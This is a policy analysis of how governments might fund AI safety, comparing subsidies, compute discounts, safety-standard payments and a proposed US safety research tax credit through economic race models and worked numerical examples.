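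| Support | Provider's *n* | Data added by each firm | Safety level | Total spending on data | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 5.5 | 8 | 60.25 | 0 |
| Half of provider's cost | 25 | 3 | 8 | 54 | 12 |
| Half of firms' costs | 1.56 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 101.2 | 50.3 |

The subsidy to the provider saves 6.25 but requires 12 of public money. If raising each unit of that money costs society 1.3, the extra cost of taxation is 3.6 and the net gain falls to 2.65. A smaller subsidy of about 40% would then be best, with a net gain of about 3.6. The government could also require the provider to reach *n* = 25 at its own expense. That would save the same 6.25, but the provider's profit would fall by 6.25 while the firms gained 12.5. Tsoy warns that overly strict requirements might drive the provider out of the market.

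### Which subsidy makes products safer

While the firms are still buying data, a subsidy to the provider raises safety only if it is large enough to put every firm above its target. In the example, this requires *n* to exceed 64, so the government would have to cover more than about 69% of the provider's costs and would spend 43 before safety rose.

If the firms have a low target (*k*ₘ = 2) and everything else is the same, the provider chooses *n* = 4.64, which gives a safety level of 2.15, and the firms buy nothing. Paying half of the provider's costs now raises safety to 2.71, at a public cost of 3.2. A subsidy to the firms has no effect until it covers about 14% of their costs, because below that level they have no reason to buy data. Paying half of their costs raises safety to 2.83, but at a public cost of 7.9.

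An official choosing between the two subsidies therefore needs to know whether clients do their own safety work. Tsoy shows that clients are more likely to stop doing this work when there are many of them, because the provider collects fees from each and so has more reason to invest.

For these results, Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike. If one of the ten firms in the first example had a target of only 4, it would buy 1.5 before the subsidy to the provider. If the provider still expanded to *n* = 25, that firm would stop buying data and its safety level would rise to 5. The subsidy would then make some products safer and leave others unchanged. Tsoy also assumes that access to the model does not let one firm drive the others out of business, which may be wrong in fast-changing industries.

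The model also omits catastrophic harm, which is a more serious limit for public policy. The firms choose *k*ₘ according to what accidents cost them, so *k*ₘ would be too low if accidents also harmed many people who never bought the product. A subsidy that makes it cheaper to keep safety at 8 would then make those people no safer. Holding companies liable for more of the harm could raise *k*ₘ, but moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would not. In Tsoy's extension of the model, the provider passes that cost back to the firms through higher fees, and safety stays the same.

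The provider in the model can charge its clients for part of the benefit, but a rival developer that copies a published method pays nothing, so the shortfall should be larger for research that helps rivals. How much rivals gain depends on how well the method fits their own systems. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a rival can reuse another developer's disclosed work when adapting its own model to customers' needs. Full disclosure halves the rival's adaptation costs when compatibility is full, and cuts them by a fifth when compatibility is only a quarter as strong.

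### Safety research with harmful spillovers

Some spillovers from safety research could make AI more dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways alignment work could increase the risk of large-scale accidents or misuse.

Alignment work may speed up capability research. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, for example, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it, and OpenAI could spend that money on training its next model. Capability researchers can also use ideas from alignment work directly. One group credited interpretability research with inspiring its work on extending the length of text a model can handle. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental effects are small, because so many people already work on capability deliberately. They also warn that applicants are more likely to pass off capability research as alignment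 in large programmes with vague definitions. Faster capability progress is a greater concern if it intensifies a race between developers.

A second danger is false confidence. A technique may make current models behave well but fail on more capable ones, and people who see only the early success may neglect other precautions. Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems and that researchers state whether they expect a method to keep working as models improve. They also want developers to remain able to change or withdraw a system after release, which is easier when customers use it through the developer's servers.

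Partial progress on safety can also lead a developer to release a system that is still too dangerous, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley problem. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 and benefit society by 20 in total, while a catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and society 2,000. The developer releases the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. Research that cuts the chance from 15% to 5% therefore leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back, with an expected loss to society of 80. If further research cut the chance to 0.5%, society would have an expected gain of 10. Under a licensing system, a regulator could block the harmful release.

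Alignment helps whoever controls an AI system, including a government that wants to use it for mass surveillance. The remedies are to keep malicious groups from getting the computing power needed to build advanced systems and from stealing or downloading models that others have built.

A research funder can limit these harms mainly through its choice of projects, because it cannot license AI systems or guard a company's models. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to favour work that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases AI's usefulness, since companies already pay for usefulness. Possible examples are detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems and deliberately creating small, misaligned models to study. Experts who reviewed the paper sometimes disagreed with its examples, which suggests that officials would also find ranking projects this way difficult.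 Guest and colleagues recommend that applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk and that outside experts look for faults in the explanation.

The paper gives arguments and examples but does not estimate how often alignment research backfires. Its authors are confident that funders can manage the problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. Harmful spillovers would still lower the amount a government should pay. In the entry model, where each unit of research brings others a benefit of 1, the best payment would fall from 0.77 to 0.46 per unit if each unit also caused harm of 0.4. If the harm exceeded the benefit, the government should pay nothing.

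### How a funder can handle spillovers

The simplest approach is to pay the developer whose research helps others. It suits the provider in Tsoy's model because one organisation's work can replace the same work at ten firms. The firms and the provider together gain 18.25 from a subsidy of 12, so the government could recover the full 12 through a tax on the industry and still leave the companies better off as a group. Recovering the subsidy would be much harder when the beneficiaries are third parties or foreign rivals.

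Funders can also support joint research between competitors, as Europe's ESPRIT programme and Japan's Very Large-Scale Integration programme did with electronics and computing firms. Customers may be worse off if the firms also cooperate on sales. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model with large spillovers, firms that also set their output jointly do even more research but produce less than firms that still compete in the market. A funder should therefore limit the agreement to research.

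Companies can take part in a joint programme while continuing their own research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both at once. In the model, joint and separate research reinforce each other, and joint research makes up 20% to 80% of the total. Hinloopen prefers subsidising firms that do their research independently and share only the results. Participation in a joint programme can also be compulsory, as it would be if governments adopted the mutual insurer that Trout proposes.

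A funder can instead make publication a condition of support, as a proposed American tax credit for safety research would. Publication spreads the benefit but reduces the developer's advantage over its rivals. In the two-firm example, raising *β* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts each firm's research by a third, from 11.4 to 7.6. Each firm's unit cost falls by 13.6 in both cases, because at the higher *β* each firm learns much more from the other, and the research costs less than half as much. A subsidy could then raise the amount of research again, the combination Spence favoured.

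Outside researchers may need access to a model as well as published findings. *Position* (2025) proposes that governments require leading developers to release small, open "analog" versions of their models. Independent researchers could use these to build safety tools, which the developers could then apply to their larger models. According to the paper, producing the small version would take developers little more than one extra training run. The benefit depends on whether methods that work on the small model also work on the large one.

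Requiring open publication is a poor fit for findings that could also speed up dangerous capabilities. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders consider sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards, perhaps through a national safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They add that this will often be the wrong choice, because fewer researchers could then check the work or build on it. A grant agreement could make publication the default and let the funder restrict a result after outside experts have reviewed it.

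## Subsidies to developers that are racing each other

A subsidy to one AI developer can affect its rivals even if none of its research spills over to them. Subsidized computing power makes the developer a stronger competitor, and its rivals may cut back on safety to keep up. Independent research teams like those in the entry model don't compete in this way, so this concern applies mainly to government support for the companies that build the most advanced systems.

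### A race with a choice between safety and performance

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models developers that buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between safety and performance. Performance determines who wins the race, and safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms all of them. Each developer tries to maximise its expected payoff:

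payoff = *σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

The winner collects a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is *σ*. A developer wins with probability *q* and loses *d* if there is a disaster. It uses *X*ₛ units of compute for safety and *X*ₚ for performance. It pays *r* for each unit, and a subsidy lowers *r*.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. Compute produces performance and safety as follows:

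performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds against the developer causing a disaster. A safety of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 5% chance of disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly its results improve as it adds compute.

The exponent *θ* represents the safety tax, which is the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equally capable unaligned one. Unless the developer adds more safety compute, doubling performance halves safety if *θ* is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *θ* is 2. A negative *θ* would mean better performance makes safety easier.

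Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations by hand, so they used a computer to find the choices at which no developer would gain by changing its own. They report four results that held across the values they tested, but they have not proved them mathematically.

### Cheaper compute for every developer

When developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and raises it if *θ* is smaller. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5*θ*). Safety rises by 19% if *θ* is 0.5, but falls by 16% if *θ* is 1.5, because the gain in performance makes the system harder to keep safe. A general subsidy for compute is therefore dangerous when safety is harder to scale up than performance.

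In an example with invented numbers, two developers have *α* = *β* = 0.5, *θ* = 2, *A* = 8.56 and *B* = 1. Compute costs 1 per unit, and a disaster causes each developer a loss equal to half the value of the prize. Each developer then uses a quarter of its compute for safety and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one of them does is 9.8%. If the government pays half the price of all compute, that chance rises to 11.2%.

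### A large subsidy to one developer

The second result is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. A developer far ahead of its rivals gains little from more performance, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. Smaller subsidies can have the opposite effect, as happens in the example when only developer 1 receives one:

| Price developer 1 pays | Its chance of winning | Its chance of causing a disaster | Rival's chance of causing one | Chance of any disaster | Public cost |
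|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 10.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 81% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 9.1% | 3.8 |

The chance of disaster returns to its starting level only when the discount reaches about 98%. At that point, the subsidy costs the government about twice the value of the prize. Other parameter values would give a different turning point, but a government should not assume it can afford a large enough subsidy.

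The result also holds only if the prize is fixed. Jensen and colleagues note that developers who value performance for its own sake, for example because they want advanced AI sooner, may keep putting compute into performance even when they have no serious rivals.

### Which developer to support

A government that can afford only a modest subsidy has to consider which developer should get it. Jensen and colleagues looked at a case in which one developer is twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and the government halves the price for one or both.

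When the safety tax is high, subsidizing the more productive of two developers is often better for safety. The subsidy widens the leader's advantage, so the leader faces less pressure and can spend more on safety. Subsidizing the weaker developer narrows the gap and increases the temptation to neglect safety. When the safety tax is very high, it is best to subsidize neither.

When the safety tax is low, which developer to subsidize depends on who can cause a disaster. If either developer can, it is better to help the weaker one, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners on it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the more productive developer whenever *θ* is above −1. An official therefore needs to know whether the danger comes mainly from the leading system or from every system under development.

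Subsidising the more cautious developer is not always safer. In the model, a developer can be cautious because it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which *A* is really 10 and the cautious developer knows this, but its rival thinks *A* is higher. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is wildly overconfident, subsidising the cautious developer is safer. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer.

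This happens because the two developers respond differently to falling behind. A cautious developer gives up relatively little safety when its rival gets a subsidy, but a less cautious one may give up a lot when the cautious developer gets the subsidy. The cautious developer's extra safety spending may not make up for that loss.

A developer may also be cautious because it expects a disaster to do more harm. The blog post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* tests this case by raising the price of compute for one developer at a time. In most of its cases, the outcome is safer when the cautious developer pays more, even if that developer is also better at producing safety. The post suggests this result may depend on the assumption that a developer can cause a disaster without winning. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, only the best-performing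 developer can cause a disaster, so a developer with no hope of winning drops out and poses no danger. Jensen and colleagues do not let developers leave the race.

### Paying for a level of safety

These results weaken the case for simple subsidies. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 paper, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit are "probably much better".

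*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a follow-up by the same researchers, considers a subsidy that developers can use only for safety, a subsidy on all spending for developers whose plans meet a safety standard, and a penalty for developers that miss the standard. All three generally do better than an unrestricted subsidy. The two policies based on the standard can be significantly better than the safety-only subsidy, both in cost and in the safety they achieve. Only a short summary is public, and it ranks the policies without giving figures. The full paper is available from the researchers on request.

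Applying the policies to the two developers in the earlier example gives the same ranking:

| Policy for both developers | Public cost | Each developer's chance of causing a disaster | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0 | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Half price for all compute | 0.17 | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Half price for safety compute only | 0.04 | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| 10% off all compute if the chance of causing a disaster is at most 4% | 0.02 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
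| Penalty of 0.005 if the chance is above 4% | 0 | 4.0% | 7.8% |

The safety-only subsidy does less well because it also encourages racing. When safety is cheap, a developer can improve performance at less risk to itself, so each developer in the example uses 11% more compute for performance. Under the certified subsidy, a developer that improves its performance must buy enough extra safety to stay within the limit, so each uses about 6% less compute for performance than it would without support.

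In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan finds a similar offset in a different model. Three laboratories race for a commercial prize, and those that develop faster are more likely to win it. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their original speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Requiring them to raise safety from 5% to 25% of their compute cuts the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%, but they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%.

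Under a certified subsidy, every developer can qualify, but each must meet the standard with the subsidy included. If a funder instead gave money to a developer chosen for its good safety record, that developer might become less safe after receiving it, and its rivals might become reckless in response. A certified subsidy also covers all of a developer's spending, so developers gain nothing by relabelling capability research as safety research.

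Developers may even welcome a penalty for missing the standard, because it can leave both of them better off. In the example, even without a subsidy, each expects a payoff of 0.334 if both meet the standard and 0.312 if neither does. But if its rival meets the standard, a developer can gain about 0.002 by missing it. Both would then go back to missing it and get the lower payoff, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 0.005 outweighs that gain, so both meet the standard and neither has to pay the penalty.

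The standard is hard to set and check. In the proposal, a third party audits developers' spending plans, but a plan shows what a developer intends to buy and may be poor evidence of how safe its system will be. An auditor would find it much harder to tell a 4% chance of disaster from a 5% chance than the example suggests. If the audit relies on the wrong evidence, the subsidy has the same problem as any badly measured per-unit payment, and it could also speed up the race.

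### The number of developers

The effect of a subsidy can also depend on how many developers are racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

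Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each can spend more on both speed and safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, more resources make AGI less safe. Reaching AGI then has a negative expected value for the firms, but they keep racing because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. This could reduce the benefits that customers usually get from competition, and a government would have to know whether the industry has more or fewer competitors than the critical number.

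In Gan's model, laboratories put 11% of their compute into capability research when two are racing, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the model's maximum, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that adding a laboratory would not change the total danger if all of them kept developing at the same speed. If each new laboratory brings its own danger, those already racing may slow down, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

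The two papers differ on what happens when one developer commits to moving cautiously, which a government might pay it to do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too, and they think a cautious public AGI project could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize compared with what a developer is worth without it. When the prize is relatively small, a little restraint by one developer makes its rivals speed up.

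### Waiting for a rival to go first

Racing firms can also launch later than would be best for them. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can either launch an AI system immediately or spend a period testing it first. An early launch can win customers, but it also reveals whether the system is safe. If the two systems are similar, the rival learns about the safety of its own without taking the risk.

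Suppose there is a 28% chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. A safe system with the whole market earns 1 in each of two periods. An unsafe system costs 4 in liability, and its owner then withdraws it. Firms that launch together split the earnings or the liability. Testing catches an unsafe system 70% of the time. A firm that launches early keeps 60% of the market when its rival arrives later.

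If both firms launch early, each expects to earn 0.16. If only one does, it expects 0.03 while the firm that waits expects 0.29. If both wait, each expects 0.07, so neither wants to go first, although they would earn more in total if at least one did. A subsidy of 0.05 for an early launch would be enough to get one firm to launch early. It could still be a bad use of public money, because the firms' liability may be much smaller than the harm to society. Choi and colleagues find that when that harm is large, it is usually best for neither firm to launch early.

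If tests caught every unsafe system, both firms in the example would wait, and each would expect 0.36. But suppose an early launcher could keep 90% of the market. Both firms would still do better if both waited, but each would prefer to launch early if it expected the other to, since launching would earn it 0.16 and waiting only 0.07. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Public money for better safety tests may therefore need to come with rules on when developers can launch. Choi and colleagues suggest direct regulation, along with liability that reflects the wider harm.

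### Rewards and sanctions

Developers could also reward or punish one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a population of developers that gradually copy more successful ones. In every round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them, which saves money and lets it move faster. Skipping them risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained.

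Suppose a developer that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast as one that takes them, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that loses it the prize. Developers as a group do better with precautions when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, because the risk then outweighs the gain in speed. But if developers copy one another, most take precautions only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, most developers skip precautions, even though they would be better off if all took them.

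A safe developer can sanction an unsafe rival by slowing it down, perhaps by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or reward another safe developer by sharing staff or knowledge to help it move faster. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Sanctions generally reduce unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, and they can work even when they slow the developer imposing them as much as the rival. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient by much more.

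When the risk is low, strong sanctions can discourage fast development that, in the model, would benefit developers as a group. Rewards don't have this effect, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when no one yet knows how risky a technology is. If the risk is clearly high, they favour sanctions.

This argument for rewards is weaker for AI systems that could harm the public. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed other people, skipping precautions would be worth the risk in fewer cases, and sanctions would be less likely to prevent worthwhile risks. In the simulation, few developers keep giving rewards, because those that do fall behind safe developers that accept help without giving any. Public funding could solve this problem, since a government can pay for rewards without falling behind in the race.

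### How far the models agree

Support that ignores how a developer behaves can make a race more dangerous in both the Jensen and Bueno de Mesquita models. In the Jensen model, the danger depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as performance improves, and in the Bueno de Mesquita model it depends on how many firms are racing. The follow-up by Jensen and colleagues and the simulation by Han and colleagues both find that penalties can work well. In the simulation, rival developers impose the penalties, which slow the penalized developer down instead of taking its money.

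Other differences come from what the developers are competing for. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition between a provider's clients generally increases safety investment, but those clients compete for customers and pay for their own accidents. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can learn from a rival's failure because the damage ends when the rival withdraws its system. If the first failure were an irreversible catastrophe, firms would have no second period in which to use the lesson.

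None of these models is fitted to data on AI developers. Gan's calibration comes closest, but its main inputs are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the 50% research share instead of estimating it. For a government considering cheap compute, the most useful missing number is probably *θ*. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments on how performance improves with compute but far fewer on how safety does, and the safety experiments cover particular benchmarks rather than the chance of a disaster. Until there is better evidence, a subsidy that depends on meeting a safety standard is a better choice than a general discount on compute, provided auditors can check whether developers meet the standard.

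## A tax credit for safety research

A tax credit for research reduces the tax a company pays as its spending on qualifying research rises. It is easier to run than a subsidy that depends on a safety standard, because the tax authority only has to check what the company spent.

The main proposal for AI safety comes from an American advocacy group. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (March 2025), asked Congress for a 25% credit on spending in eight areas of research. They include alignment, robustness, interpretability and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, fairness and the ways people and AI systems work together. To claim the credit, a company would have to:

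- spend more on this research than it did the year before;
- publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them;
- maintain a public policy on how it assesses and handles the risks of its systems.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

### What the formula pays

The memo does not specify whether the 25% credit applies to all of a company's spending on safety research or only to the increase. A worked example in Iskandar Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a companion piece from the same group, shows that it applies to all of it. In the example, an imaginary developer with $40 million of qualifying research receives 25% of the full amount, or $10 million. A company that raised its safety research from $100 million to $120 million would therefore receive $30 million, whereas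 a credit on the increase alone would pay $5 million.

Haykel also calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income, which describes a deduction rather than a credit. A $10 million credit cuts the tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21% corporate tax saves only $2.1 million. With a deduction, the company spending $120 million would save $6.3 million, about 5% of its research costs. The phrase is probably a slip, since the rest of the proposal describes a credit, but a bill would have to specify which is meant because a credit is worth nearly five times as much.

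Under Haykel's formula, the rule about the previous year's spending creates a cliff. A company that spends $100 million two years running gets nothing in the second year, but would get $25 million if it spent a dollar more that year. Companies can also lose credit by doing large projects early. Suppose a company that spent $100 million last year has $270 million to spend over the next two years. If it spends $120 million and then $150 million, it qualifies in both years and gets $67.5 million. If it spends $150 million first and then $120 million, it qualifies only in the first year and gets $37.5 million.

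A fast-growing company can easily meet the rule. If a developer's total research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion while safety research grows from $100 million to $120 million, safety falls from 10% of the budget to 6%. The developer still receives $30 million, even if it had planned the increase before the credit existed. A rule that safety's share of research must not fall would be harder to meet through growth alone.

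### Paying only for the increase

The flat credit gives this company $25 million for the first $100 million of research, which it may well have done anyway. Paying only for the increase avoids that expense, but it weakens the incentive if the base is last year's spending. An extra dollar of research earns 25 cents this year and raises next year's base by a dollar, so the company loses 25 cents of credit next year. At a 10% discount rate, the extra dollar is worth:

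0.25 − 0.25/1.10 ≈ 0.023

A 25% credit on the increase therefore cuts the cost of additional research by about 2.3%, as long as the company expects to claim again next year. The saving is also about 2.3% for a permanent increase, because a company that adds $1 million a year of safety research receives $250,000 once and nothing afterwards.

Raising the rate is a poor remedy. To make an extra dollar of research spending worth 25 cents to a company, the government would have to pay 275% of the increase. A company with steady spending could then spend an extra $10 million on useless research for one year, collect $27.5 million and cut back the next year. Even at 25%, the credit rewards erratic budgets. A company that spends $100 million every year gets nothing, while one that alternates between zero and $200 million gets $50 million every other year. Companies cannot hire and dismiss researchers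 that quickly, but they can shift purchases of computing power from one year to the next. They would also have reason to postpone research until the scheme's last year, because extra spending then would not reduce a later credit.

The ordinary American research credit has a milder version of this problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). Its more popular form pays 14% of research spending above a base, which is half the company's average spending over the previous three years. Each extra dollar raises the base by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduces the effective rate to about 8%. The other form pays 20% of spending above a different base. For nearly all companies, that base is half of their current-year spending, so the effective rate is 10%. The Congressional Research Service concludes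 that these rules target additional research no better than a flat credit would.

The table applies each design, at a 25% rate, to the company that raises its spending from $100 million to $120 million. It assumes that the company spent $100 million in each earlier year and will keep qualifying.

| What the 25% applies to | Tax saved this year | Value of an extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
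| All spending | $30m | 25 cents |
| All spending, but as exempt income | $6.3m | 5.3 cents |
| Spending above half the three-year average | $17.5m | 14.6 cents |
| Increase over last year | $5m | 2.3 cents |
| Spending above a fixed $100m | $5m | 25 cents |

A fixed base gives the full incentive at the lowest cost, and it has the same effect as the entry charge in the entry model. But the base is hard to choose, because a new company has no history and an old figure soon becomes outdated in an industry that grows this fast. For companies that are old enough, for example, the 20% form of the American credit still uses the ratio of research to sales between 1984 and 1988.

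### The proposal in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Republicans to include the credit in the large tax and budget bill of 2025. Axios judged at the time that lawmakers would accept a financial incentive more easily than regulation, in which Republicans had almost no interest. The credit did not become law. The bill that passed once again let companies deduct research costs immediately, whatever the research was for. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed four federal research credits, none of them for AI safety.

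The public fight over AI in the bill was about a different clause, which would have stopped states from regulating AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators against it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The vote does not show what senators thought of a safety credit.

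Without a credit for safety research, the tax system favours research in general. The Congressional Research Service calls research the most favoured investment in the federal tax code, and the ordinary research credit is officially forecast to cost $188.9 billion over five years. OpenAI has asked the government to let companies claim this credit for computing capacity they reserve in other firms' data centres, and a Bloomberg Tax column, *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, supports the request. The change would make computing power cheaper for both safety and capability research. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a general discount like this can raise the chance of disaster.

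### Consumer credits and recapture

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose a broader scheme that combines a credit for safety research with incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters to politicians who think the United States is in a race with China.

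Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, gives an example of the credit for consumers. A business choosing between two AI providers might receive a 10% tax credit on each token it buys from the one with a safety certificate. The certificate would cover properties that customers may not pay for on their own, such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse. Foreign developers would also have an incentive to get certified, because they would need the certificate to compete for American customers on equal terms. Arbel compares the credit to American tax breaks for energy-efficient goods, which led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products.

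Recapture gives a developer a reason to stay safe after it has claimed the credit, but the sums may be too small to matter. A company that claimed $30 million for safety research would return at most $30 million, however much harm its system did, and one that never claimed the credit would return nothing. Taking back the ordinary research credit as well would put more money at stake. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included tax penalties that rise with non-compliance, which could reach developers that never claim the credit. Revenue from recapture and penalties falls as developers behave better, so public safety research would need another source of money.

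Arbel's case for incentives over mandates is mainly political. He writes that mandates have little organised support in Washington and face strong industry pressure, whereas senators can support a tax credit without restricting any American company. He also thinks incentives would improve later regulation, because nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good rules. Research paid for now could supply that knowledge, and courts could treat the practices it produces as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. He accepts that incentives alone may not bring every developer up to a high standard.

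Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of treatments won approval in the following decades. Arbel argues that drug companies already had money and that the credit changed which projects they spent it on. Similarly, OpenAI had computing power to use for safety research and promised a fifth of it to a safety team, but by Arbel's account the team got only 1% to 2%. One weakness of the comparison is that the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals do not measure the effect of the credit alone. Another is that officials can check whether a drug treats a rare disease much more easily than whether a research project makes AI safer.

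### Evidence from Britain

Better evidence on how companies respond comes from the British research tax relief, which, like Haykel's formula, applies to all qualifying spending. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, used a change in the relief's rules as a natural experiment. Smaller companies received more generous relief than large ones, and in August 2008 the government doubled the size limits, raising the limit on assets, for example, from €43 million to €86 million. This cut the after-tax cost of research by about a fifth for newly eligible companies.

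The researchers compared 5,744 companies whose assets in 2007 were within €25 million of the new €86 million limit. Companies just below the limit should have been much like those just above it, apart from their access to the better terms. Companies could hardly have adjusted their size to qualify, since the government confirmed the starting date less than a month ahead, and there was no unusual cluster of companies below the limit in 2007.

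From 2009 to 2011, companies just below the limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than those just above it, compared with an average of £74,000 before the change. They also filed about 0.05 more patents a year, compared with an earlier average of 0.066, and the effect on patents lasted up to seven years. Other companies working on similar technologies also patented more, which is evidence of spillovers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that, across the whole scheme, each dollar of tax relief produced about two dollars of private research between 2006 and 2011.

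These results probably overstate what a credit would do at a leading AI developer. The published version of the study, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), attributes the large effects to companies that were short of finance. British tax relief also let small companies with no profits exchange their losses for cash. A developer that can raise billions from investors is not short of finance, so its response would depend more on whether safety research looks worthwhile at the lower after-tax cost.

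The weakest response that fits the British data, a 1.4% rise in research for each 1% fall in its cost, gives a cautious estimate. If safety research responded as strongly, a flat 25% credit would raise it from $100 million to about $150 million and cost $37.4 million, so each public dollar would add about $1.33 of research. If research rose only 0.5% for each 1% fall in its cost, it would reach $115.5 million, and each public dollar would add 54 cents. The Congressional Research Service reports that most estimates for business research in general run from 1% to 4%, but none of them concerns AI safety.

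The proposed 25% rate is high compared with what ordinary research would justify. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the best credit is 14% if research returns twice as much to society as to the company, 21% if it returns four times as much and 26.6% if it returns twenty times as much. A developer that could claim the safety credit on top of the ordinary credit, which is worth 8.2% on average, would receive about 33%. A rate that high could be justified for research that prevents catastrophes, but these estimates are based on the returns from ordinary business research.

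### Relabelled research

Companies can also claim more research without doing more. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2021) of Chinese companies around a cut-off in the corporate tax rules. The tax break raised reported research, but about 30% of the increase was other spending that companies had relabelled as research. If the same share applied to the $50 million increase in the example above, only $35 million would be new safety research, and each public dollar would add 93 cents of research instead of $1.33.

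Companies in Britain did not need a patent to claim the relief, so the rise in patenting suggests that at least part of the extra research was real. AI safety has no comparable measure of output, so a developer that spends $2 billion on capability research might reclassify 5% of it as safety research and collect $25 million in tax credits without changing anyone's work.

Arbel says the most serious objection to these subsidies is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. He acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even when nobody has worked on safety. But he argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to build capability, so it would be irrational, and bad for their reputation, to design elaborate schemes that divert a modest safety subsidy towards it. He overlooks a simpler abuse, in which a developer claims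 the credit for work it was already doing. The developer's reputation would also suffer only if someone found out.

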